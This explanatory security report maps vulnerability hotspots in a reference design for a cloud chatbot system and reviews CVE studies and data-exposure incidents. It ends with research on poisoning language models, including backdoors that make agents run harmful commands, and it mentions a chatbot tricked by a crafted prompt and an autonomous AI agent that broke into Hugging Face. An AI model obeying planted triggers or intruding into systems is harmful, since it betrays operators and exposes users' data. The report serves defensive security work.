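# Where vulnerabilities enter cloud AI systems, and how to map them in a reference design

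## What are the parts of a cloud machine-learning system, and what makes one a hotspot?

A cloud machine-learning system consists of storage, programs and network services that a company rents from a cloud provider to turn raw data into a trained model and use it. The model is a file of numbers derived from examples, together with the code that runs it, and makes up a small part of the system. Other parts bring data in, move finished models out, and carry questions and answers between the model and its users.

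A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit, and a threat is something that could go wrong if they do. Hotspots are the parts and connections of a system where vulnerabilities concentrate. A team that finds them on a design drawing can move a part or remove a connection before anyone builds the system.

### From raw data to an answer

A company that wants a chatbot to answer its customers starts by collecting documents, such as product manuals, web pages and old conversations with support staff. These go into object storage, the cloud's general-purpose file store, where files sit in named "buckets" and any program with the right permission can read or write them over the network. A bucket holds whatever a permitted program puts there, so its contents deserve only as much trust as their origin. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation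 (OpenSSF), recommends that teams give each bucket an explicit trust level and separate access rules, because one pipeline often mixes data from several suppliers with pages from web crawls.

A data-preparation job then cleans the documents. A job is a program that starts, works through a task and stops, while a server keeps running and waits for requests. Both usually run in containers, which package a program with the libraries it depends on so that it behaves the same on different machines. A machine starts a container from a file called a container image. The data-preparation job saves the cleaned text in another store, partly as training examples and partly as a searchable index.

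Data scientists explore the prepared data in notebooks, documents that mix text with live code and run the code on a cloud machine. Once they have settled on a method, they move the work to a training pipeline. The company downloads a public language model from a model hub, a website where developers publish models, and fine-tunes it, which means continuing its training on the company's own examples.

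To start a training job on SageMaker, the machine-learning service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the customer names a container image and the storage location of the training data, as AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker Provides Training Information* explains. The sample request in AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker AI Runs Your Training Image* also names a role, meaning the account under which the job runs, and a bucket for the output. A training job is therefore mostly a list of pointers, and anyone who can alter what a pointer refers to can alter the job without changing the request.

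The finished model goes into a model registry, which stores each version and its approval status. A deployment job copies an approved version to an inference server, the program that loads the model and runs it on new input. A gateway checks each customer's question and passes it to the inference server. The server looks up relevant passages in the search index and adds them to the model's input with the question, a step called retrieval, and the model writes an answer. The server logs the exchange, and the company uses the logs in the next round of training.

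OpenSSF draws the whole lifecycle as a loop of nine stages, from planning through data work, training and serving to monitoring, with retraining whenever new data comes in. This matters for security because what a customer types may become training data within a few months.

### Identities and the metadata service

A program must use an account to read a bucket. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes accounts used by an application or computing workload rather than a person. This report calls such an account a service identity. An operator usually attaches the identity to a machine, and every application on that machine can then access whatever the identity can access.

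The program still needs credentials to prove which identity it has. Operators used to write passwords into the code or copy them onto each machine. Cloud providers replaced this with the metadata service, an internal address that only software on the machine can reach. A program gets temporary credentials from this address. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, the provider rotates them automatically and makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

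This removed the problem of stray passwords, but code now gets access simply by running on the machine. Google Cloud warns that, by default, any code running on a machine can obtain a token for the attached identity, even a process under a low-privilege user such as Linux's *nobody*. This includes the company's own application, scripts that end users submit, code from a remote repository, and startup scripts from a storage bucket.

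An attacker can sometimes get credentials without running code on the machine. If a server on the machine fetches web addresses on request, the attacker may be able to make it fetch the metadata service's internal address, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF). In 2019 AWS introduced a second version of its metadata service, which gives credentials only to software that has first opened a session, using a type of request that misconfigured proxies and firewalls rarely forward. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* reports that, based on the company's analysis of real vulnerabilities, this blocks the vast majority of these attacks. It doesn't stop hostile code already on the machine, which can open a session like any other program.

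What an attacker can do with the credentials depends on the permissions behind them. Some Google Cloud services create a default identity for machines whose owner has not chosen one. Unless the organisation's settings prevent it, that identity may have a role that can read and modify everything in the project. When applications share an identity, its permissions grow over time because each application needs different ones. The audit log also records the identity but not the application that used it.

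### Who secures what

The provider secures part of the system and the customer secures the rest. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. The split depends on whether the customer rents a finished application (software as a service), a managed platform to build on (platform as a service) or bare machines and storage (infrastructure as a service). According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, customers remain responsible for their data, devices, accounts and identities under every arrangement. So even on a fully managed service, the customer sets the permissions that limit how far an intruder can get.

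Responsibility can be divided between AWS and the customer even within a single training job. A SageMaker training job accepts settings as environment variables, and AWS tells customers in *CreateTrainingJob* not to put passwords or tokens in them. If someone puts a secret there and it leaks, the customer is responsible, although AWS runs the service.

Using a model from an outside supplier divides responsibility for security among more parties. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project of the standards body OASIS, gives the example of a chatbot that an attacker tricks with a crafted prompt into revealing personal data from a connected database. The model's supplier is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such prompts and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for keeping its tenants'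 processes apart. The application's developer is responsible for checking inputs and limiting what the chatbot can read, while the organisation that deploys it must have classified the data and prepared for incidents. A company that builds and runs its own chatbot therefore has both the developer's and the deployer's responsibilities. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for every component, but for rented infrastructure its summary matrix marks all five layers of the system as both customer-owned and provider-managed.

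### The reference design

For a long time, architects had little guidance to follow. In *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024) examined 42 resources from 20 organisations that practitioners commonly consult and found no architectural guidance for AI-based systems. They also searched the academic literature, narrowing 1,161 articles to three, from which they drew 16 guidelines. OpenSSF, one of the 20 organisations, has since published a reference architecture.

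A reference design is a generic drawing of a system's parts and connections. A team makes it before implementation and can reuse it for many concrete systems. The one below shows the company with the chatbot. It has 13 parts: three outside parties (X), four stores (S) and six processes (P). The right-hand column gives the least access each process needs, assuming each has its own service identity.

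| Part | Role in the example | Least access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| X1 data sources | Websites, suppliers and others whose documents the company collects | – |
| X2 public model hub | Source of the language model that the company adapts | – |
| X3 users | Customers who ask questions | – |
| S1 raw data | Documents as they arrived | – |
| S2 prepared data and search index | Training examples and searchable passages | – |
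| S3 model registry | Trained models with versions and approval status | – |
| S4 log and feedback store | Questions, answers and users' ratings | – |
| P1 data preparation | Collects and cleans documents | Read and write S1, read S4, write S2 |
| P2 notebooks | Exploration and drafting of training code | Read S2, submit code to P3 |
| P3 training pipeline | Fine-tunes the public model | Read S2, download from X2, write S3 |
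| P4 deployment job | Puts an approved model into service | Read S3, update P5 |
| P5 inference server | Runs the model | Read S2, write S4 |
| P6 gateway | Checks requests and passes them on | Call P5 |

Fifteen flows connect the parts.

| Flow | Route | What travels |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | X1 to P1 | Outside documents |
| F2 | Between P1 and S1 | Raw documents, stored and read back |
| F3 | P1 to S2 | Training examples and index entries |
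| F4 | S2 to P2 | Data for exploration |
| F5 | S2 to P3 | Training data |
| F6 | X2 to P3 | The public model |
| F7 | P2 to P3 | Training code |
| F8 | P3 to S3 | The fine-tuned model |
| F9 | S3 to P4 | An approved model |
| F10 | P4 to P5 | The model going into service |
| F11 | Between X3 and P6 | Questions and answers |
| F12 | Between P6 and P5 | Checked requests and the model's replies |
| F13 | S2 to P5 | Retrieved passages |
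| F14 | P5 to S4 | Logs and feedback |
| F15 | S4 to P1 | Feedback for retraining |

The reference design broadly agrees with the general architecture in *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), drawn for the Japan AI Safety Institute. That architecture separates a training environment from an operation environment and lets data from operation flow back into fine-tuning. However, *Securing AI Systems* assumes ordinary security is in place and sets aside, for instance, the theft of a model through plain unauthorised access. A team protecting a real system has to account for ordinary security too, so the reference design includes the notebooks, the registry, the deployment job and the gateway, none of which the paper lists as components.

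The two tables can be drawn as a data-flow diagram, which shows outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. Most methods for finding threats start with such a diagram. The analyst then adds trust boundaries, which are lines across each flow that carries data or requests between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. F11 crosses the most obvious boundary, between the public and the company, but there are less obvious ones inside the system.

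Even a rough diagram can show what a system is missing. Shostack + Friends' *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, a post on a security blog, sketches three systems that look similar except for where their training data comes from. One is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from Twitter users in 2016. The post says the sketch is probably inaccurate, since Microsoft did not retrain a full model after every message, but it still shows that nothing checks the quality of data from the public before it is used for training. In the reference design, feedback goes through P1 before it reaches training, so the company could check it there, but would still have to build the check.

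### Design flaws and coding bugs

Suppose the gateway P6 should turn away customers whose accounts have closed, but a programmer writes the comparison the wrong way round, so the gateway admits exactly the people it should refuse. This is a bug in a single line of code. A test or a careful reader can find it, and correcting the line fixes it.

If the company runs P3 and P5 under one service identity to reduce administration, the inference server can write to the registry, because training has to. An intruder who takes over the server, which handles text from the public, can then replace the models in S3. This is a design flaw that a scan of the source code will not find, because every line works as intended and the mistake lies in how the parts are combined. To repair it, the company must split the identity, work out which permissions each half needs, and change whatever relied on the old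 arrangement.

In *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws*, Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014) distinguish bugs from flaws. A bug is a problem in the implementation, while a flaw comes from a mistake or oversight in the design, even if it ends up expressed in code. They thought security work had focused far more on bugs. Their list of flaws came from a workshop whose participants pooled findings from their own design reviews and from outside data, so it reflects expert experience more than measurement. The training organisation SANS, following the software-security author Gary McGraw, adds that bugs are numerous and fairly easy to find by scanning, while flaws are more fundamental and cost more to fix. A drawing of the system's parts will show a flaw like the shared identity above, but not a bug like a reversed comparison.

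### Three tests for a hotspot

Google Cloud advises customers not to run code from less protected sources on machines that have a privileged identity attached. The advice combines three conditions, and each makes a question that a team can put to any part of a design:

1. Input: can an outsider shape what arrives there?
2. Execution: does the part execute or interpret what arrives?
3. Reach: what can the part's service identity read, write or start?

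A part is a hotspot when the first two answers are yes and the third is something the company would hate to lose. This is a working definition for this reference, not an industry standard.

The input test has to follow the data flows all the way back to their source. A customer never sends data directly to the training pipeline, but the customer's words still reach it in six steps: through the gateway (F11), to the inference server (F12), into the logs (F14), back to data preparation (F15), into the prepared data (F3) and on to training (F5). Arce and colleagues advise designers to assume that data from an untrusted client is compromised until proven otherwise. That assumption still holds after the data has passed through several of the company's own stores, unless a check along the way has shown the data to be safe.

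Components execute data to different degrees. A bucket only stores a file, a program that parses the file does more with it, and a program that runs instructions from the file lets the file control what it does. Arce and colleagues tell designers to keep data strictly separate from control instructions, and they trace injection attacks, such as those on databases, to mixing the two. Machine learning mixes them in two places that newcomers tend to overlook. Some formats for saved models can carry code that runs when a program loads the file. A language model also receives the company's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved passages as one stretch of text, so a sentence in a document can work as a command. Kiribuchi and colleagues include both attacks among their eleven types, as code injection and prompt injection.

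Google Cloud illustrates reach with an identity that has full access to a bucket of sensitive files. The identity is effectively as valuable as the bucket, and an attacker may find it the easier target. The right-hand column of the parts table gives the minimum reach each part needs. A team has to compare that minimum with the permissions it plans to grant, and any excess is reach the system does not need. Reach also extends downstream. P3 can write only to the registry, but P4 installs models from the registry in P5, so an attacker who controls training can gain control over what customers hear.

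By these tests, P3 is a clear hotspot. It receives a public model, notebook code and data containing customers' words, it runs the code and loads the model, and its output goes into service. P6 is less of a hotspot than its position at the entrance to the system suggests. Outsiders write to it directly, but it only parses and forwards what they send, and its identity can call only P5. If it also held keys to several outside model providers, as many real gateways do, its reach would be much greater.

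For a flow, the questions apply to the part that receives it. A store runs nothing and has no identity in this design, so the execution and reach tests apply to the processes that read from it. S3, for example, is dangerous because P4 and P5 act on what it holds. These tests miss stores that are directly exposed. If the company leaves S4 open to the internet, anyone can take its customers' conversations without shaping or executing anything. For every store, a team should therefore also reverse the reach test by listing who can reach the contents, starting with the public.

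## Where have vulnerabilities been found so far?

The three tests identify the training pipeline, P3, as a hotspot. This result comes from reasoning about a drawing, but it can be checked against public records of real flaws. Many of these records use the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which gives a number to each publicly known flaw in a product. Maintainers also publish notices, called advisories, that describe a flaw and the versions it affects.

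Most of the vulnerabilities found so far are of kinds that security engineers knew long before language models. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) covers 295 advisories for packages related to large language models. The largest group is injection flaws, which let an outsider's text run as code or as a command. Code injection is the most common single weakness, with 24 cases. Unsafe deserialisation, in which loading a saved file runs code hidden inside it, has 22. The study found no coding weakness unique to language models. For a team drawing a reference design, where these flaws occur in a system matters more than what kind they are.

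### Four patterns across projects

In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied vulnerabilities in open-source AI infrastructure, the reusable software that developers use to train models, serve them and connect them to other tools. They gathered public disclosures since January 2024 from advisory databases, vendors' write-ups and the bug-reporting platform huntr. The 597 records they kept cover only 251 vulnerabilities, in 18 projects, because several sources often describe the same flaw.

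For 232 of the vulnerabilities, the public description explains what triggers the flaw. The researchers grouped these by the kind of flaw and by the job of the surrounding code, because two projects with flaws labeled "injection", for example, may not have made the same mistake. The table lists the strongest patterns across projects, and its last column applies them to the reference design.

| Pattern | Vulnerabilities | Projects | Where it could arise |
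|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion in serving interfaces | 16 | 4 | P5, P6 |
| Access-control bypass | 13 | 4 | P6, and any notebook server or registry with its own web page |
| Server-side request forgery | 11 | 7 | P1 and P5, if they fetch addresses that outsiders supply |
| Unsafe deserialisation of models | 9 | 5 | P3, P5 |

Resource exhaustion means that a request uses so much memory or computing time that the server stops answering anyone else. The size of this group shows a gap in the three tests. An attacker who exhausts the inference server needs no permissions and reads nothing, so the reach test misses the attack even though customers lose their chatbot. For P5 and P6, a team should therefore also ask what happens to other users when one request needs a lot of memory or computing time.

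Server-side request forgery has fewer cases but is the most widespread, with 11 vulnerabilities in seven projects. AI software often fetches models, documents or images from an address in a request, so the flaw can appear in many unrelated programs. On a cloud machine, it can expose credentials from the metadata service.

The deserialisation cases support the earlier conclusion about P3. But the four patterns together cover only 49 of the 232 vulnerabilities, about a fifth, so a team that checks only for these patterns will miss most of the known flaws.

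### Why independent projects repeat the same flaw

Developers who copy code also copy its flaws, but projects written separately can have the same flaws too. Dong and colleagues compared seven popular frameworks for training models and found that they share much of their structure. For example, six can resume training from a saved checkpoint, and six connect to the same serving engine, vLLM. The researchers inferred these features from file and folder names, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how the programs behave. Still, it suggests that flaws recur because developers who face the same task and use the same libraries tend to connect them in similar places.

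Flaws in two of these frameworks show how this happens. LLaMA-Factory has a web page where a user can enter the location of an adapter, a small file that modifies a larger model. The program passes that location to a loading function that can run code hidden in the file. ms-swift offers the same feature, but its web page issues a command that starts a separate training program, which then loads the file. A tool that traces function calls through the source code can fail to follow the path past that command. In both projects, the training code accepts any location from the web page and loads the file without checking it.

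On a data-flow diagram, the two projects would look almost the same. Each would have an outside party, a process that takes a location, and a process that loads what it finds there. This is a good reason to map hotspots on a reference design, since a diagram shows the connection that caused both flaws without the coding differences that hid the second.

InfraScope, a system of AI agents, was built to test whether one disclosure can lead to others. It starts from a known flaw and looks for its equivalent elsewhere. In a benchmark with eight known flaws and 20 target projects, it reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. Across the benchmark and a case study, it found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities. So far, 11 have been acknowledged and four have CVE numbers.

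Vulnerabilities also recur within a single project. The agent framework llama_index had more than 17 variants of SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider's text run as a database command. They were spread across modules that did the same job for different databases, and each module built queries in the same unsafe way.

### What developers report

Advisories cover only formally disclosed flaws. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, studied developer discussions, where problems come up earlier and less formally. They started from models on the public hub Hugging Face, followed links to the matching code projects on GitHub, and collected about 2.2 million discussions from the two sites. A trained classifier picked out 312,868 that appeared to concern security. Only 320 of these, about one in a thousand, had a link to a CVE number.

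The researchers read a sample of 753 posts and labelled the problems in each, often with more than one label.

| Theme | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 62% |
| External tools and services | 339 | 22% |
| Model | 164 | 11% |
| Data | 77 | 5% |

The software figure includes 325 compatibility faults, such as crashes caused by incompatible libraries. These count as security issues under the study's definition, which covers accidental loss of service, but many readers would call them ordinary bugs. Without them, software still accounts for just over half of the labels, and data's share rises only to 6%.

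About half of the sample comes from Hugging Face, where people discuss models, even though GitHub supplied 97% of the security discussions. If anything, the sample gives extra weight to problems with models, so a focus on places where people discuss code does not explain the low share of model and data problems.

Unsafe deserialisation appears again, with 85 instances. Another 182 labels concern deployment and infrastructure, where the most common problems are insecure default settings and users' misconfigurations. In one discussion about ComfyUI, an image-generation program, a developer warned that users had exposed more than 1,000 installations to the public internet by copying a start-up option they did not understand.

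Developers also had far more remedies for system and software problems than for data problems. The researchers found 369 labels for solutions in system and software but only six for data. A developer can upgrade a vulnerable library but has no comparable routine step when they suspect that a training set contains harmful examples.

### Flaws that arrive with other software

The 201 labels for insecure dependencies in the same sample mostly concern outdated packages with known flaws. A dependency is a library or program that a project needs to run. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) traced such flaws by searching the issue pages of popular machine-learning projects on GitHub for CVE numbers. It linked the vulnerabilities to 227 dependencies. The machine-learning library TensorFlow had the most occurrences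 (184), and denial of service was the most frequent type of vulnerability (951).

These figures are less reliable than those of the other two studies. A CVE number on an issue page shows only that somebody mentioned a flaw, and the project may never use the vulnerable code. The repository with the most vulnerabilities is a collection of Python tutorials, and the Linux kernel and the text editor vim rank second and third among the dependencies. The paper also gives the number of GitHub projects as 834 in one place and 845 in another. The figures still support the more modest conclusion that vulnerabilities in one shared component can affect several repositories. The image library Pillow has only 24 occurrences, but they affect 11 repositories, more than any other dependency in the top ten.

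In the reference design, P3 and P5 each run in a container with dozens of libraries. These libraries are part of the risk, but a diagram of processes and flows doesn't show them, so a team needs a separate list of what each container holds.

Models can also arrive inside other software. The cloud-security company Wiz, which belongs to Google, examined configuration data from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026), 63% of organisations ran AI models themselves. Of those, 68% received at least some models through third-party software, and 18% received all of them that way. Wiz sells tools for finding such models, so it benefits if customers worry about them. The figures show what organisations have installed, not whether any of it is vulnerable. Still, a team has reason to doubt that F6,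 from the public hub to the training pipeline, is the only route by which outside models enter its system.

### Is the data or the infrastructure the bigger problem?

Experts disagree about where the main risk lies. In Dark Reading's *How to Secure Machine Learning*, Gary McGraw attributed 60% or more of the security risk to the datasets used to train, test and operate a system. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* places most real-world failures in orchestration and "glue code", the code that joins components and decides what runs next. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* reports that many teams find failures more likely in the gaps between components than at the most obvious boundaries.

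The counts give McGraw's estimate little support. Data received 5% of the labels in the developer study. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues), a report from the security vendor TrendAI, classified 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025 and assigned 12.4% to data pipelines. But McGraw was estimating risk, which depends on damage as well as the number of flaws. McGraw's 60% is a personal estimate informed by a design-level risk analysis at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), and the article shows no calculation for it.

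In *Training the Data Elephant in the AI Room*, McGraw (2022) later judged the estimate too low, because a system in daily use can expose far more data than its training did. In the reference design, that data would be the customers' questions, which pass through P6 and P5 and collect in S4. This is a sound reason to protect S4, but it doesn't justify any particular percentage. McGraw also disclosed an advisory role at Protopia AI, which works on limiting such exposure. BIML, which McGraw co-founded, has since published *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), and a percentage of total risk is the kind of measurement a security meter would give.

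RAND offers no count either. The closest categories in the TrendAI report are agentic AI (systems that act on their own) and tools and applications for language models. Together they make up at most 26% of the CVEs since 2018. For 2025 alone the figure is at most 48%, after the agentic category grew from 74 CVEs to 263 in a year. Both figures assume that the categories don't overlap, and many of these flaws are in finished applications and don't involve glue code. "Most" is therefore too strong for the recorded vulnerabilities, although the trend is toward RAND's claim.

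Microsoft's claim is harder to test, because the CVE catalogue lists every flaw under a product. A gap between two products gets an entry only if someone assigns the fault to one of them, as happened with LLaMA-Factory. The patterns that Dong and colleagues found are mixed evidence. The 20 cases of request forgery and unsafe deserialisation fit Microsoft's description, since one part of a program accepts an address or a file and another acts on it unchecked. The 16 cases of resource exhaustion count against it, since they arise at the serving interface, which is one of the most obvious boundaries in a system.

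Part of the disagreement comes from sorting the same event in different ways. Suppose an attacker makes P5 fetch an internal address, obtains its credentials and copies the prepared data in S2. McGraw could count this as a data risk, because the company loses data. RAND could file it under identity or connecting code, because the attacker got in there. Both would be right, and a team marking up a design needs to know both the entry point, which shows where to put a control, and the data at stake, which shows how much that control matters.

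Evidence from three differently designed studies and a vendor's classification suggests that people have found more vulnerabilities in infrastructure than elsewhere in cloud AI systems. Data does not come first in any of these sources.

### What the counts leave out

CVE numbers are assigned to flaws in products. If a company leaves a bucket open to the public, or gives P3 and P5 the same service identity, the product has worked as designed, so the mistake gets no CVE number. Misconfigurations therefore rarely appear in vulnerability counts, however common they are. Scans of live systems can catch some of them. In data that SiliconANGLE reported, at least 80% of cloud environments contained servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, and 5% had at least one such server exposed to the internet.

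Vulnerability counts also rise when people search harder. AI-related CVEs jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, and Girnus and colleagues attribute the spike to Google's systematic audit of TensorFlow. The same audit may help explain why TensorFlow leads the list of vulnerable dependencies. All 251 vulnerabilities in the infrastructure study come from just 18 of the 688 projects the researchers collected. Some of the other projects may be safer, but many have probably had less scrutiny, and InfraScope's discoveries show that a determined search can find many more vulnerabilities.

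Poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, barely shows up in these records. An attacker who plants misleading documents among the sources in X1 changes the data but not the software. Maintainers have no faulty version to withdraw, and so no reason to issue an advisory, and the company may never notice. Reporting channels add to the problem. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, reports that the policies lag behind incidents in covering the AI vulnerabilities exploited, though vendors may already accept such reports under more general rules. The low counts for data are therefore weak evidence against McGraw.

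Finally, the categories with the most flaws don't always have the highest share of severe ones. Graphics processors and their software account for 51.4% of the CVEs in the TrendAI report, but only 18% of those are rated high or critical in severity. The AI supply chain, which includes model registries and package managers, accounts for 1.9% of the CVEs, and 46.5% of those are high or critical. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found a similar contrast. Most vulnerabilities in language-model projects were conventional, but 51.2% of the vulnerabilities involving the model itself were critical, a much higher share than among the rest.

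A severity rating describes a flaw in general and does not account for the system that contains it. For example, a deserialisation flaw does limited harm in a job that can read only one bucket of public manuals, but a great deal of harm in P3, whose service identity can write to the model registry.

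## What goes wrong where data is stored and prepared?

Vulnerability catalogues rarely list open storage buckets or planted documents, so the evidence on data stores comes from incident reports and from experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupt training data. This part of the reference design runs from the outside sources (X1) through data preparation (P1) to the raw data (S1) and the prepared data and search index (S2). It also includes the log and feedback store (S4).

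Outsiders may be able to read a data store, change its contents, or add to it. Cloud permissions can allow any one of these without the others, so a team should check each one separately.

| Store | If outsiders can read it | If they can change it | If they can add to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 raw data | They see suppliers' documents and old support conversations | Altered documents reach S2 the next time P1 runs | Normal operation: anyone whose pages P1 collects adds to S1 |
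| S2 prepared data and search index | They see what the model learns from and looks up | Answers change once P5 retrieves an altered passage, and the model changes at the next training run | Planted text arrives through P1 with everything else |
| S4 log and feedback store | They see customers' conversations | They can falsify ratings or delete traces of an attack | Normal operation: every customer adds to S4 |

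Outsiders add to S1 and S4 whenever the system works as intended, so tighter permissions cannot stop them. No outsider should be able to read or change any of the three stores, but several companies have made this possible by how they shared or connected one.

### Stores that outsiders could open

In 2020 Microsoft researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link to download them from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which lets anyone who has the link use the storage behind it. The creator of a SAS token chooses how much of the storage it covers, what it allows and when it expires.

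According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, this token covered the whole storage account. Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The token was due to expire in October 2021, but someone extended it to October 2051. Wiz found the link in June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft said the mistake exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

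The token also let anyone who had it overwrite and delete files. The models were in a format that can contain code, so an attacker could have replaced them with files that ran malicious code on the computers of people who downloaded them.

One design decision behind the exposure was to keep public models and private backups in the same storage account, so a single over-broad setting exposed both. Another was to share files through links whose access tokens administrators could not see. A user's browser creates this kind of token, Azure keeps no record of it, and the account still looks private to anyone who inspects it. In the reference design, such a link would be a sixteenth flow, from S1 or S2 straight to the public, that the diagram would not show. The team should decide at the design stage which stores staff may share from, and disable link-sharing on the others.

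In January 2025 Wiz examined the internet-facing servers of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and within minutes found a log database that required no login. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. Anyone who connected had full control of the database and could have changed the logs as well as read them. DeepSeek promptly closed off access to the database after Wiz reported it.

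DeepSeek's main mistake was making an internal log reachable from the internet without authentication. S4 does not need a public address, because only P5 writes to it and only P1 reads it. Logging keys alongside conversations made the exposure worse, because anyone who read the logs would have obtained both private text and credentials that might open other systems.

A similar exposure came to light in October 2026 at 302.ai, which sells access to models from several companies. The news site Cybernews found one of the company's Azure storage buckets open to the public. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Some logs contained home addresses and dates of birth, and some came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, much like the one in the reference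 design. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental but could not establish its cause, and it found no sign of malicious access.

The cause is clearer for Chat & Ask AI, a chatbot app that stored its conversations in Google Firebase, a platform for running the server side of mobile apps. 404 Media reported that a misconfiguration let anyone register as an "authenticated" user and reach the stored data, and that a security researcher accessed 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. The app's maker fixed the problem within hours of hearing about it in January 2026. According to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*, the same researcher then tested 200 iPhone apps and found the flaw in 103.

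These apps checked whether a caller had logged in but not whether the data belonged to that caller. The AI toy company Bondu seems to have made the same mistake. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) reports that anyone with a Gmail account could open more than 50,000 children's chat logs. A note on a diagram that a store "requires login" can hide this problem, so the note should specify who may read which records.

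The reference company runs its own model, so S4 holds the main copy of its customers' conversations. When a company sends questions to an outside provider, the provider's logs may hold a second copy. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a breach at one such provider that exposed some chats from users of Notion's AI features. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos put uniquely marked web addresses and credentials into about two million prompts to popular AI services between July and November 2026, and that third parties opened the addresses and used the credentials. A team that uses an outside provider should draw the provider's logs as another store, as sensitive as S4.

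Outsiders can also break in through data preparation, because P1 opens files that strangers have made. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, an autonomous AI agent broke into the model hub Hugging Face in July 2026 through a program that loads datasets, and that program leaked secrets. P1 is a hotspot by all three tests because outsiders shape its input, it interprets that input, and its identity can read S4 and write to S2.

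### How many documents does it take to poison a model?

An attacker who can only add documents may try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to describe such attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controls. Even 0.1% of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text, so larger models seemed harder to poison.

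Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish to each training set. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it encountered the trigger, then produce gibberish.

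The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the effect of a fixed number of poisoned ones.

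People who cite this number often leave out the result's limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour that is easy to measure, and more complicated behaviours may need more examples. A second backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German, became weaker with further training on clean data. The team did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

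Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed that last question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by training three models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then using clean post-training to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent produced the command in 92.7% of test cases when the trigger was ordinary text, and in 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. A case counted if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on normal tasks, so ordinary quality tests would have missed the backdoor.

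The backdoor therefore survived, but at a dose of 0.1% of that data, which is about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, success fell to 1.4%, compared with 20.0% in the comparable run at the full dose. Hu and colleagues did not test 250 documents, and their results at 2,500 give little reason to expect that 250 could reliably plant a harmful action that survives post-training.

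Fine-tuning matters more directly to the reference company because the company prepares its fine-tuning data itself. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter model with different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but the attack needed more of them. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that success also depends on which poisoned examples are used. Different selections gave success rates from 3% to 80% with the same model, clean data and number of poisoned examples. A team should therefore not treat 250, or any other number, as a safe limit.

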